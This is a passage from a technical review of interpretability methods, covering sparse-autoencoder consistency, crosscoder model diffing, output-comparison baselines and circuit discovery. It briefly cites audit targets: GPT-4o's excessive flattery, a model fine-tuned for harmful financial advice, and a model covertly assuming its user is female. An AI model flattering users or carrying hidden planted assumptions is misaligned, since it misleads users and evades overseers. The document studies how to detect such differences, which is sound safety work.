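Another simulation had 800 true features, some much more common than others, and dictionaries with only 80 entries. The number of entries a group of features received was roughly proportional to the group's frequency raised to the power 1.4. A group that was ten times as common therefore got about 25 times as many entries, and the dictionaries represented rare groups poorly even though they were just as real. In a further simulation with a long tail of very rare features, rarer features also recurred less reliably from run to run.

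The dictionaries for Pythia-160M show the same pattern. The 127 rarest features, active at most 2.4 times per million tokens, had an average similarity of 0.514 to their partners. The 33 most common had an average of 0.964. A rule that keeps only recurring features would therefore discard rare features at a much higher rate than common ones. This is a serious problem for anyone worried about unusual behaviour, because a feature connected with it may rarely be active in ordinary text.

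Some of the features the rule discards are probably noise. Paulo and Belrose had a language model describe each feature, then measured how well the description distinguished text that activates the feature from text that doesn't. Features found in more of the nine dictionaries had better descriptions on average, but many features found in only one dictionary also had good descriptions. One responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1, well above the average of 0.72. Its closest available partner in the other dictionary had a similarity of 0.10 and responded to something unrelated. Rarity doesn't fully explain why some features aren't shared, since many unshared features were active more often than features that all nine dictionaries shared.

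A good description still doesn't show that the model uses a feature. Lan and colleagues cite research in which sparse autoencoders trained on a transformer with random weights produced features about as interpretable as those from a trained one, though most were simple, such as features for a single token. The Supreme Court feature may reflect a pattern in legal text that the model doesn't use. Ablating the feature and checking the model's predictions on legal citations would help settle this, but counting how many dictionaries contain it would not.

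Song and colleagues want researchers to report consistency by feature frequency, not to discard inconsistent features. They leave the problem of rare but potentially critical features to future work. They accept that features from a single run are useful for exploration, and object mainly to basing claims about causes or safety on them. Their call for better measurement is reasonable, but choosing dictionaries by consistency score alone would be harmful, because it could favour dictionaries that represent common features well and omit rare ones.

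### Different answers for different questions about code

In *What, Where, and How*, Wilam (2026) compared two code-writing models, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-V1-6.7B, using grammatical constructs such as the for loop, 58 from Python and 57 from Rust. He used these instead of dictionaries because a programming language's grammar supplies the same list of constructs for every model, while the dictionaries of different models have no built-in correspondence.

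For each construct, he ran many prompts containing it and recorded which neurons were active in all of them. He then removed the neurons that were also active whenever the keyword appeared outside its usual role, for example in a comment. If 1,000 neurons were active for every `for` loop and 900 of them were also active for the bare word "for", the remaining 100 would give the construct a score of 0.1.

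These scores peak around layers 17 to 19 of 28 in Qwen, but at layers 6 and 7 of 32 in DeepSeek. Each model has a similar peak for both languages. A researcher who studied only Qwen and concluded that models handle code structure in their later layers would look in the wrong place in DeepSeek.

The two models rank constructs by score more similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.638 for Python and 0.673 for Rust. Wilam also compared seven pairs of equivalent constructs, such as the for loop in Python and in Rust, and measured how many neurons each model uses for both. The models rank the seven pairs in a broadly similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.79 on the published figures, but DeepSeek shares almost twice as many neurons between the languages as Qwen does. Wilam concludes that universality holds for what a model represents, but not for where or how it does so.

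This division is more informative than a single similarity score because other researchers can use it to decide which findings to carry over to a new model and which to measure again. The evidence for it is still limited. Wilam compared only two models and tested the neurons by ablation only in Qwen and only for Python, where four of the seven constructs he reports passed clearly. He also explains the scores largely by how ambiguous a keyword is, so two models could produce the same ranking because both respond to the same keywords, without processing the constructs in the same way. For six Python keywords, very few of DeepSeek's neurons pass the activity threshold before layers 10 to 12, so its early peak may partly reflect ratios of small numbers.

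Wilam also reports that nine Rust keywords connected with types and traits (a trait declares what a type can do) activate heavily overlapping sets of neurons in layer 14 of Qwen. He lists this group as undetected in DeepSeek. If he looked only at layer 14 there, that result is hard to interpret, because DeepSeek's code structure peaks much earlier. The group might exist in DeepSeek's layer 6 or 7, or Qwen might organise Rust in a way that DeepSeek doesn't.

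### Reporting the features that did not match

To judge an unmatched feature, a reader needs to know which step removed it. A matching study should therefore report, for every pair of layers, how many features each filter removed and the similarity score before and after. Lan and colleagues come close to this. The study should also list the discarded features, with each one's frequency, best correlation in the other model and a few examples of the text that activates it, so that readers can check whether the punctuation filter removed something important.

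The study also needs a baseline from within each model. A 30% match with another model is impressive if a second dictionary for the same model recovers only 42% of the features, but poor if it recovers 90%. Both figures have to come from the same matching method and filters to be comparable. Because rare features recur less often, the study should report the figures separately for common and rare features.

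Researchers can't run every test on thousands of unmatched features, but they can test a random sample from each frequency band. As with unmatched neurons, they can try to predict each feature from the other model's activations and ablate it in its own model. If the prediction succeeds, the other model has the information but its dictionary didn't capture it. A feature is a good candidate for a mechanism that only one of the models has if it recurs in several dictionaries of its own model, can't be predicted from the other model's activations, and changes its own model's output when ablated.

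## Crosscoders and the features that only one model has

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder with a single dictionary that researchers train on two models at once, so they don't have to match the entries of separate dictionaries afterwards. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method partly for model diffing, which means comparing two models' internals to find what differs. That purpose makes model diffing the natural remedy for abstractive reification. But crosscoders have their own biases, the best known of which is towards what the models share.

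A crosscoder receives the activations of models A and B for the same token. From the two together it computes one strength *f*ᵢ for each dictionary entry, then uses the same strengths to approximate both sets of activations:

*x*ᴬ ≈ *c*ᴬ + Σᵢ *f*ᵢ*a*ᵢ

*x*ᴮ ≈ *c*ᴮ + Σᵢ *f*ᵢ*b*ᵢ

Each entry has two directions, *a*ᵢ in model A and *b*ᵢ in model B. It counts as a single feature because it is active on the same text in both models. The directions need not resemble each other, and the models can have different numbers of dimensions.

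Training minimises a joint loss:

loss = *E*ᴬ + *E*ᴮ + *λ* Σᵢ *f*ᵢ(‖*a*ᵢ‖ + ‖*b*ᵢ‖)

Here *E*ᴬ and *E*ᴮ are the squared errors of the two approximations, ‖*a*ᵢ‖ is the length of a direction, and *λ* sets the size of the penalty on active entries. If an entry helps to approximate only model A, any length in *b*ᵢ adds to the penalty without reducing the error, so training should shrink *b*ᵢ to nothing. Researchers therefore classify entries by their relative decoder norm:

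*r*ᵢ = ‖*a*ᵢ‖ / (‖*a*ᵢ‖ + ‖*b*ᵢ‖)

A value near 1 marks a feature as exclusive to model A, a value near 0 marks it as exclusive to model B, and a value near 0.5 marks it as shared.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million entries on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and of the base model that Anthropic fine-tuned to make it. The relative norms formed three clear clusters. Each model had between four and five thousand exclusive features, and the rest were shared. Lindsey and colleagues called the work preliminary and said that they had cherry-picked their examples and that most of the exclusive features were not immediately interpretable.

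Almost all the shared features had similar directions in the two models, as expected when one model is a fine-tuned version of the other. But for a few thousand, the directions were unrelated or opposed. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuned model uses these concepts in a new way, but did not investigate. If they are right, the "shared" cluster contains thousands of changes that a search of the two exclusive clusters would miss.

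They also compared three models of increasing size, using ten layers from each, and sorted the features into four groups according to where they were strongest. One group covered the early layers of all three models, and another covered the late layers. In the middle layers, one group belonged to the smallest model and the other to the two larger ones. This suggests that new kinds of representation appear in the middle layers as models grow, so findings from a small model may carry over less well there than in the early or late layers.

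### Shared concepts that look exclusive

A relative norm of 0 or 1 can be an artefact of the penalty. In *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (2025), Dumas, Minder and Nanda discuss a crosscoder that they and their colleagues trained on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. Judging by the norms, thousands of features were exclusive to the chat model, but most of them looked like noise.

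To check the labels, they measured how much each entry contributes to each model's actual activations. For each entry and model, they found the multiplier *β* that, applied to the entry's strength times its direction, best fits the model's activations. They then divided the base model's *β* by the chat model's. The ratio should be near 0 for a feature that only the chat model has and near 1 for a shared feature. Most of the features labeled exclusive were present in both models at different intensities.

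Dumas and colleagues trace the false labels to two effects of the penalty. One is shrinkage. Suppose that on some token a concept adds a vector of length 0.3 to the chat model's activations and one of length 0.2 to the base model's, and that *λ* is 0.4. For a single concept, the loss is lowest when each approximated vector is shorter than the real one by *λ*/2, or 0.2. The approximated vectors then have length 0.1 in the chat model and zero in the base model. The true relative norm is 0.6, but the crosscoder gives 1, so a concept that is only 1.5 times as strong in the chat model appears to be missing from the base model.

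One concept can also split into two entries. If a concept has a length of 1 in both models, a shared entry adds 2*λ* to the penalty, and so does a pair of entries, one for each model (*λ* + *λ*). The penalty therefore doesn't favor the shared entry, and researchers who find the pair will count one concept as two differences between the models.

Dumas and colleagues removed both effects by replacing the penalty with BatchTopK, a version of TopK that limits the number of active entries across a whole batch of tokens instead of for each token. Without a penalty on strength, nothing shrinks, and a concept split across two entries now takes up two of the limited places instead of one. The false chat-only features disappeared, and the new crosscoder found more real ones, which people could interpret. One was active on the claim that the Eiffel Tower is in Texas but not on the claim that it is in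 Paris, and others responded to different kinds of requests that the chat model declines.

### Why training favours shared features

The same limit on active entries gives shared features an advantage. Suppose a token has room for one more active entry. An entry for a shared concept would remove one unit of squared error in each model, or two in total, while an entry for a concept exclusive to model A would remove one unit in that model alone. The exclusive entry would have to remove more than two units to be the better choice.

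The original penalty does not create this advantage, because it counts a shared entry's length in both models. But the dictionary's limited size favours shared entries under either penalty. Suppose the last entry could represent either a shared concept that occurs in 10 of every 10,000 tokens or an exclusive concept that occurs in 15. If representing a concept removes one unit of error per occurrence in each model that has it, then, leaving the penalty aside, the shared concept reduces error by 20 units and the exclusive one by 15. The dictionary will therefore tend to include the shared concept, even though the exclusive one is more common.

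Dumas and colleagues found that the chat-only features their BatchTopK crosscoder learned were active unusually often, presumably because a feature exclusive to one model had to be especially useful to be learned. The crosscoder may have missed rarer differences between the models. This compounds the tendency of ordinary dictionaries to represent rare features poorly and inconsistently.

A difference between the models that doesn't get its own entry may end up inside a shared one. For example, suppose both models represent song lyrics, but only model A also represents a reason to decline requests for them. Both models' activations change consistently on such requests, so a single entry that is active on them will reduce the error for both. That entry will have a substantial length in each model and count as shared. Someone reading the results would correctly learn that both models have a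 feature for requests about lyrics, but not that they respond to those requests differently.

A crosscoder's training objective gives less weight to features that only one model has, so researchers can overlook these features without deciding to. The direction of the error is therefore predictable, as it was in the group selection models that Wimsatt studied.

When one model is a fine-tuned version of the other, there is a simple alternative to the crosscoder. Dumas and colleagues subtracted the base model's activations from the chat model's, which mostly cancels out what the two share, and trained an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the result. To compare the methods, they added each method's estimate of the difference to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured how much of the gap to the real chat model's predictions this closed.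 The crosscoder's estimate closed 60% of the gap, but the part of the difference it missed also closed 60%. The estimate from the autoencoder trained on differences closed 88%, and the part it missed closed 30%.

But subtraction only makes sense if the two models use the same coordinates, so comparing models from different developers still requires something like a crosscoder.

### Reserving part of the dictionary for each model

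Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, tried to counteract the bias by changing the design. Their Dedicated Feature Crosscoder divides the dictionary into three sections before training. Entries in the first can approximate only model A, entries in the second only model B, and entries in the third both. In their main experiments, the dictionary had 131,072 entries, with 5% reserved for each model and 90% shared.

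An entry reserved for model A has a direction of exactly zero length in model B, and errors in reconstructing model B's activations do not affect how the entry is learned. But in a standard crosscoder, even the entries most biased towards one model keep some connection to the other. When Jiralerspong and Bricken trained a standard crosscoder on a Llama and a Qwen model, the 500 entries most biased towards Llama had an average relative norm of 0.888. An entry with that value has a direction about eight times as long in Llama as in Qwen.

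They first tested the design on artificial data with a known right answer. They created 2,048 concepts, each a random direction in a 256-dimensional space. Two imaginary models shared most of these concepts, but 51 were exclusive to model A and another 51 to model B. To imitate models with unrelated coordinates, they applied a random transformation to all of model B's directions. They then generated 800 million pairs of activations by adding up a few active concepts at a time, and counted a concept as recovered if the cosine similarity between its direction and some entry's direction was above 0.8.

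Jiralerspong and Bricken compared the new design with a standard crosscoder and an earlier variant that sets aside some entries for what the models share. All three learned the exclusive concepts later than the shared ones. The new design shortened the delay and recovered more of the exclusive concepts, especially when the dictionary had fewer entries than there were concepts, which they consider the most realistic case. The delay probably persists because only a limited number of entries can be active at once, so entries reserved for one model still compete with shared ones, and an active shared entry reduces the error in both models.

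The improvement in recall (the proportion of exclusive concepts found) generally came with more false positives. Some of these were shared concepts that had ended up in a reserved section, and others matched no concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken argue that this is a good trade in a safety audit, where missing a dangerous feature is worse than checking a harmless one. That's reasonable as long as someone can check the extra features.

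The number of exclusive features is also meaningless as a finding, because researchers choose the size of the reserved sections in advance. A crosscoder trained on two copies of the same model would still have about 13,000 entries that can serve only one of them. A useful control would compare two models that differ only in their random seeds. If their reserved sections filled with features that looked as exclusive as those from Llama and Qwen, most of the apparent differences between Llama and Qwen would need no special explanation.

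### What the reserved sections contained

Jiralerspong and Bricken compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, from the American company Meta, with Qwen3-8B, from the Chinese company Alibaba. They also compared GPT-OSS-20B, from OpenAI, with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. They used activations from the middle layers on 100 million pairs of tokens, half from web pages and half from conversations with chatbots. Because the models divide text into tokens differently, they lined up the smallest matching stretches of text and compared the activations at the last token of each. For example, if one model has "1989" as a single token and the other splits it into "198" and "9", they compared the activations at "1989" with those at "9".

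Before looking for differences, they checked that the shared section connected the models. They took directions in Llama's activations associated with flattery, malice and making things up. None of these directions closely matched a single dictionary entry. They expressed each one as a mixture of ten shared features, then built the same mixture from those features' directions in Qwen. When they steered Qwen with these mixtures, it showed much the same traits as Llama. Much evidently carries over between models from different companies, and a crosscoder is a practical way to translate it.

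The part of the crosscoder reserved for Qwen contains a feature labeled "Chinese Communist Party alignment". Without steering, Qwen declined to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. Suppressing the feature led it to give a more truthful answer, and amplifying the feature produced something close to propaganda. There were also narrower features for Taiwan, Hong Kong and China's loans to developing countries. Amplifying any of these made Qwen bring up official Chinese positions when asked "What's on your mind?"

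The section reserved for Llama contained a feature for American exceptionalism. Amplifying it turned balanced answers about the United States into claims of American superiority, but suppressing it had no clear effect. To test whether the feature represented national pride in general, the researchers amplified it while asking Llama to describe China, India and Italy. Llama described the United States each time.

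Jiralerspong and Bricken compared GPT-OSS-20B with the DeepSeek model and found a feature in GPT-OSS-20B that affects whether the model declines requests on copyright grounds. Amplifying it made the model decline harmless requests, such as one for a sandwich recipe. Suppressing it made refusals less common, but the model mostly made up text rather than accurately reproducing protected works. Earlier research on censorship in Chinese models had led Jiralerspong and Bricken to expect political differences, but they had not known about the copyright feature, so it is their best evidence that the method can reveal differences nobody was looking for.

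They also found a party alignment feature in the DeepSeek model, and they treat this as a replication in a separate Chinese model. But DeepSeek built this model on Qwen3-8B, as its name indicates. The feature could well have come from Qwen, so the second finding adds less evidence than one from an unrelated model would.

### What the exclusivity score measures

To check that these features were exclusive, Jiralerspong and Bricken used a test that does not depend on the crosscoder. They trained a linear map to convert one model's activations into the other's, and used it to translate a feature's direction. They then steered the first model with the original direction and the second with the translation, and asked a Claude model to rate the similarity of the effects from 1 to 5. The exclusivity score is 6 minus this rating, so a feature whose effect does not transfer at all scores 5.

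All the political features from the first comparison scored 5, as did the three main features from the second. Across a larger sample, the reserved entries of the new design scored 5 more often than the most lopsided entries of a standard crosscoder, many of which scored 1. This is decent evidence that the new design better isolates directions that don't translate between models.

It is much weaker evidence that one of the models lacks something. Jiralerspong and Bricken publish a random sample of features with the maximum score. Llama's include descriptions of severe winter weather and of hiking trails, which Qwen can presumably represent too. Qwen's include leap-year calculations and the terminology of Django, a tool for building websites.

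One of their worked examples suggests what may be going wrong. Amplifying a Llama feature for floating islands made Llama talk about them. Amplifying the translated direction in Qwen made it repeat phrases about "the user" until its output became incoherent. The judge had instructions to ignore incoherence and consider only whether both models moved towards the same subject, so the feature received the maximum score for exclusivity. But a bad translation would have produced the same score even if Qwen had the concept.

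The same problem affects a further test, which steered both models across 30 questions with each of the two main political features. Steering with American exceptionalism had a strong effect in Llama and left Qwen at the lowest possible rating. A reserved feature has no direction of its own in the other model, so any test there depends on a translation, and nobody knows whether the translation failed or there was nothing to translate. Steering each feature in its own model requires no translation, so those results show that the directions affect what Llama and Qwen write, whatever the other model contains.

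Jiralerspong and Bricken claim only that Qwen has a distinct direction with no direct linear counterpart in Llama, not that Llama lacks information about the party's positions. According to the automatic labelling, the Qwen feature is most active on text about human rights, dissent and persecution in China. Llama can presumably represent that subject too, but the connection between the subject and a particular way of responding to it may be peculiar to Qwen.

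### Sorting thousands of candidates

Jiralerspong and Bricken say that most of the features in the reserved sections do not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. In the comparison of Llama with Qwen, 9,262 of the reserved features were active and interpretable, too many to examine by hand. They asked Claude to flag the ones that might matter, which reduced the number to 602. They presented five as having a clear meaning and a clear effect under steering.

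The flagging instructions covered features related to harmful or worrying content, such as discrimination, censorship, deception and violence. The crosscoder didn't need such a list, but the screening did, so a difference outside the usual concerns could have been among the thousands of features that nobody looked at. This limits the method's ability to find "unknown unknowns", the purpose for which Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend it.

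About seven in ten of the flagged features concerned violence, hacking or sexual content, and many had a close equivalent in the other model's reserved section. Yet both models refused the relevant prompts in similar ways. These pairs may be shared concepts that the crosscoder split in two, like those Dumas and colleagues found. Alternatively, as Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest, the models may produce similar refusals through different internal mechanisms. That would be important for universality, because the models would share a function without sharing its representation. The political features had no such equivalents, which is another reason to take them more seriously than the rest.

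Whether a feature appeared also depended on the training run. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained one standard crosscoder and five of the new design on Llama and Qwen. Three of the five reserved 5% of the dictionary for each model and differed only in their random seeds. The other two reserved 3% and 1% per model, respectively.

| Feature | Model | Runs of the new design that found it (of 5) | Found by the standard crosscoder |
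|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese Communist Party alignment | Qwen | 5 | Yes |
| American exceptionalism | Llama | 4 | No |
| China's loans to developing countries | Qwen | 3 | No |
| Hong Kong's status | Qwen | 2 | No |
| Taiwan's status | Qwen | 2 | No |
| Falun Gong | Qwen | 1 | No |
| Origins of COVID-19 | Qwen | 1 | No |
| South China Sea | Qwen | 1 | No |
| Native American history | Llama | 1 | No |
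| Conservative hostility to media and elites | Llama | 1 | No |

The standard crosscoder's version of the party feature ranked 1,898th by relative norm, so someone who examined only the thousand most exclusive features would have missed it.

Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026), a summary for a general audience, calls the findings reasonably consistent because the first two features appeared in five and four of the five runs, respectively. This depends on what counts as the same feature. In one run, the automatic description of the party feature refers to Chinese human rights issues and the persecution of activists. In another, it refers to authoritarian governments in general, particularly communist ones, and in a third to the governments of China and North Korea. These could be one feature under several descriptions or several overlapping features, and the count of five out of five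 is based only on what they have in common. Jiralerspong and Bricken published every description, so readers can judge for themselves.

Anthropic also points out that the method does not show where a feature came from. Developers may have trained the behaviour deliberately, or it may have emerged from the training data. Llama and Qwen differ in design, data and fine-tuning, so comparing them can't show which of these differences is responsible. To find out, researchers would need pairs of models that differ in only one of them.

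### Low similarity between independently trained models

*Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati, 2026) illustrates how easily a measure can mislead when the models being compared differ in design. It compares an ordinary language model with a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many specialised subnetworks. Both models had five layers and learned from the same billion tokens of scientific papers, computer code and simple stories.

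A standard crosscoder classified many features as shared, but for most of these, the direction in one model had a cosine similarity near zero with the direction in the other. Chaudhari and colleagues concluded that standard crosscoders overestimate how much two models share when their activations differ substantially.

The conclusion may be true, but low similarity is no evidence for it, because the two models were trained independently from scratch. The coordinates a model uses depend largely on its random starting weights. Suppose model A represents French text by the direction (1, 0) and computer code by (0, 1). Model B has the same arrangement rotated by 90 degrees, with French at (0, 1) and code at (−1, 0). If model B's later layers are adapted to the rotated arrangement, the two models can behave identically. Yet the cosine similarity between their directions is 0 for both French and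 code. If the rotation were 180 degrees instead, both similarities would be −1.

In a space with hundreds of dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost always close to perpendicular. Every feature of two independently trained models should therefore have a similarity near zero, including the features they share. Jiralerspong and Bricken built this into their artificial data by using a random transformation that gave even the shared concepts different directions in the two models. The measure was informative for Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model only because Sonnet was developed from that base model.

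Chaudhari and colleagues responded to the low similarities by forcing some entries to use the same direction in both models, which guaranteed those entries a similarity of about 1. The constraint also makes a shared entry less useful. If a concept has perpendicular directions of length 1 in the two models, the best single direction for both lies halfway between them and leaves half a unit of squared error in each. The entry removes one unit of error in total, no more than an exclusive entry would, whereas a shared entry with two free directions would remove both units. This may partly explain why the settings that had worked for fine-tuned models gave Chaudhari and colleagues poor results.

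Their final crosscoder had 18,940 shared features, 3,226 exclusive to the ordinary model and 910 exclusive to the mixture-of-experts model, and they conclude that the mixture-of-experts model has fewer but more specialised features. However, the features exclusive to the mixture-of-experts model were active on more tokens than the shared features, and a feature that responds to more of the text would usually count as less specialised. They leave the question of what the features represent to future research. They also compared only one model of each kind, so the difference between 3,226 and 910 may partly reflect chance differences between two training runs.

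A crosscoder could still overestimate sharing, as the song lyrics example illustrates, but a better test would not depend on the raw directions. Researchers could try to predict a feature's activity from each model's activations separately. If this works for only one model, the label "shared" is wrong. They could also compare the distances between features within each model, as Lan and colleagues did. Rotating a model's coordinates changes neither result.

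### Comparing outputs alone

Jiralerspong and Bricken, Dumas and colleagues, and Anthropic's summary all suggest that model diffing might have caught the excessive flattery in OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o. But flattery is easy to see in a model's answers, so comparing answers from the old and new versions might have worked as well.

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, tested two methods of this kind. Both start from two models' answers to the same 1,000 prompts from real conversations with chatbots. In the simpler one, a language model lists the differences between each pair of answers, and another step groups them and summarises each group as a hypothesis, such as that one model uses more tables. In the other, a third model processes all the answers, and a sparse autoencoder attached to it shows which features are active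 more often on one model's answers than on the other's. A judge model then checked the hypotheses against answers to 500 new prompts.

The two methods did about equally well at predicting which model had written an answer. The simpler one tended to describe behaviour, while the autoencoder picked out particular words and symbols. Both detected, for example, that a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used more tables than the stable version. Kempf and colleagues confirmed this by counting the answers with tables, which made up 0.7% of the stable version's answers and 13.9% of the preview's. Both methods also detected that a Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice gave harmful advice, although this affected only 3.4% of the new answers.

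Kempf and colleagues show that a sparse autoencoder adds little when it only has outputs to work with. This does not show that outputs are as informative as internals, because the autoencoder analyzed text through a third model and neither method had access to the internals of the models being compared. They also did not test a crosscoder.

In one experiment, Kempf and colleagues used a Gemma model fine-tuned to assume that its user is female. Neither method detected the assumption, though both identified side effects of the fine-tuning, such as shorter and less detailed answers. They found that few of the prompts gave the model an occasion to reveal the assumption, and that its answers never stated it. They think researchers with access to the model's internals could plausibly have found the assumption, but did not test this.

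Rare behaviour causes a similar problem. If a difference appears in one answer in 1,000, a random sample of 1,000 prompts has a 37% chance of containing no example of it. A crosscoder can reveal the difference without the model displaying the behaviour, because the relevant feature may be active whenever the model reads about the subject. The Qwen feature was active on text about Chinese dissidents, so researchers could find it without asking Qwen the right question. They still had to ask such questions afterwards to learn what the feature does.

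Researchers could therefore combine the two approaches, using a crosscoder to identify subjects on which two models may differ and then comparing the models' answers to check whether they do. To find out whether the crosscoder is worth the considerable resources it requires, researchers would have to plant known differences in pairs of models, some obvious in ordinary conversation and others not, and count how many each approach finds. Dumas and colleagues have begun building tools for such tests on fine-tuned models.

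## One circuit for a task, across prompts and across models

Researchers can lose variation even when they study only one model, because they usually work out how it does a task by averaging over many prompts. The average favours components that matter on most of the prompts, so researchers are already looking for what prompts have in common, much as they would look for what models have in common.

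### How researchers find a circuit

The best-known circuit in a language model comes from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". This task is called indirect object identification. They filled 15 templates with random names, places and objects to make prompts. For each prompt they recorded the logit difference, the model's raw score for the right name minus its raw score for the other name. Across 100,000 prompts the difference averaged 3.56, and the model scored the right name higher 99.3% of the time.

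To find the attention heads responsible, they paired each prompt with an altered one that has three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Paul gave a drink to". The grammar is the same, but no name is repeated, so there is no single right answer. They replaced one head's output on the original prompt with its output on the altered prompt, and measured how far the average logit difference fell. They started with the heads that affect the output directly and worked backwards.

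The resulting circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven classes. Three classes perform the main steps. Duplicate-token heads detect, at the second "John", that the name has occurred before. S-inhibition heads use this information to reduce later heads' attention to "John". Name-mover heads then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. Wang and colleagues summarise the algorithm as finding all the names, removing any repeated ones, and outputting the one that is left.

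Researchers have since automated most of this. For every connection *e* between two components and every prompt *x*ᵢ, a program estimates how much the output would change if the connection carried the signal from the altered prompt. It then averages the estimates over all *n* prompts:

*s*(*e*) = (1/*n*) Σᵢ *s*(*e*, *x*ᵢ)

The circuit consists of the connections with the highest averages, usually as many as it takes to reproduce 80% of the model's performance. Researchers call the reproduced share the circuit's faithfulness:

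faithfulness = (*m*(*C*) − *m*(∅)) / (*m*(*G*) − *m*(∅))

Here *m*(*G*) is the average logit difference of the whole model, *m*(*C*) is the average when everything outside the circuit receives signals from the altered prompts, and *m*(∅) is the average when the entire model does. A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit does as well as the whole model. Scores above 1 and below 0 are possible.

Averaging across prompts can easily drop a rare mechanism from the circuit. Suppose a model handles 90 of 100 prompts through connection P and the other 10 through connection Q, and that each adds 4 to the logit difference on its own prompts. A third connection, R, adds 0.5 on every prompt. The averages are 3.6 for P, 0.5 for R and 0.4 for Q, so R ranks above Q. A circuit made of P and R has a faithfulness of 91% and comfortably passes the threshold, but on the ten prompts that depend on Q, it reproduces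 only 11% of the model's performance.

### A stable algorithm with changing heads

The strongest evidence that circuits generalise comes from *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, by Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024). They looked for circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights, at many points during training on 300 billion tokens. Their four tasks included indirect object identification, for which they used 70 prompts.

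Name-mover heads appeared after roughly 2 to 8 billion tokens of training in models of every size that learned the task, as performance improved or just before. But the heads filling this role changed during training. In Pythia-160m, head 6 of layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped acting as one at about 30 billion. Other heads took over, and the model's performance on the task held up.

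Tigges and colleagues also tested whether the algorithm had changed, first working it out for the fully trained model. For each step, they then ablated the heads of the expected type and divided the effect by that of ablating everything that could have contributed to the step. The resulting shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that act directly on the output. The shares stayed fairly steady as heads entered and left the circuit, and they were also high in the larger models.

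A researcher who listed only the heads that all checkpoints share would have missed this continuity. The more abstract description is more useful here because it still applies after the heads change. But the evidence for it is incomplete. The test measures how far the model follows an algorithm the researchers already have in mind, and with a share just above 50%, much of what the model does could still work some other way.

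The models also differed. Pythia-160m doesn't use duplicate-token heads for this task, while the larger models do. A more serious difference concerns copy-suppression heads, which lower the score of a word that has already appeared and that the model is about to predict. In GPT-2 small these heads lower the score of "Mary", the right answer, while in Pythia they help by lowering the score of "John". Tigges and colleagues explain that in Pythia both names already have high scores before these heads act, and the heads then lower the score of the name that occurs more often.

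Copy-suppression heads follow the same rule in GPT-2 and Pythia, but their effect depends on what they receive from the rest of the network. A list of components shared by the two models would correctly include them, but predicting the effect of ablating them in Pythia from the GPT-2 circuit would give the wrong direction.

All the Pythia models share a design and training data, so their agreement shows mainly that the algorithm stays the same across model sizes. Tigges and colleagues say they can't tell whether their results hold for other model families. They also think it very possible that harder tasks, which allow more solutions, would show a different pattern.

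### Circuits for variants of one task

In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) asked whether a model handles all the prompts for a task in the same way. They began by deliberately mixing tasks, including addition and entity binding, in which the model reads which object is in which box and then has to name the contents of one box. In Llama 3.1 8B, the addition circuit had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on entity binding. The entity-binding circuit scored 0.60 on its own task and 0.12 on addition.

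They then ran the usual procedure on a half-and-half mixture of the two. It produced a single circuit that scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding. Of its connections, 28% belonged to both separate circuits, 15% only to the addition circuit, 55% only to the entity-binding circuit, and 2% to neither. Someone who saw only the high scores could easily take this for one mechanism that performs both tasks.

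Averaging can therefore drop a mechanism that few prompts use, as in the example of connection Q, or merge mechanisms that are each common enough to be kept. A merged circuit keeps all their components but doesn't show which prompts use which ones. Averaging doesn't always produce such a circuit. With a cruder scoring method, the mixed circuit for the same two tasks scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on entity binding.

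Rai and colleagues next looked for the same problem within single tasks. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, with 600 prompts each for finding a circuit and 200 for testing it. The variants of indirect object identification include one with three people and one that replaces the names with "Person X" and "Person Y". They tested each variant's circuit on a second variant and compared it with the second variant's own circuit. They counted the transfer as a failure if the first circuit did worse by more than they would expect from the choice of test prompts.

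The researchers compared 136 pairs of variants across three models. In 43 pairs, each variant's circuit worked on the other variant. In 86, only one circuit did, and in 7, neither did. These totals depend heavily on which variants the researchers wrote, because 101 of the pairs come from entity binding. Circuits transferred both ways in all 9 pairs from a task about completing repeated sequences, but in only 3 of the 21 pairs from indirect object identification.

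When only one of two circuits transfers to the other's prompts, the most likely explanation is often that the harder variant of the task requires everything the easier one does, and more. In Llama, the two-person circuit scored 0.57 on three-person prompts, compared with 0.98 for the three-person circuit. The three-person circuit also scored 0.98 on two-person prompts, higher than the two-person circuit's 0.90.

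Rai and colleagues regard the seven pairs that fail in both directions as their best evidence for distinct mechanisms. Three involve the position of the box in entity binding, and one compares three-person prompts in Llama with prompts that contain an extra sentence. The other three are the change from names to letters, which fails both ways in every model:

| Model | Name circuit on letter prompts | Letter prompts' own circuit | Letter circuit on name prompts | Name prompts' own circuit |
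|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.90 |

The transferred circuits still reproduce more than half of the model's performance, so the "failure" is partial. The variant also changes more than the names. Its prompts end in "Person", which has already occurred three times, each time followed by a letter. An induction head could use these earlier occurrences to predict a letter, which it could not do when the prompt ends in "gave a drink to".

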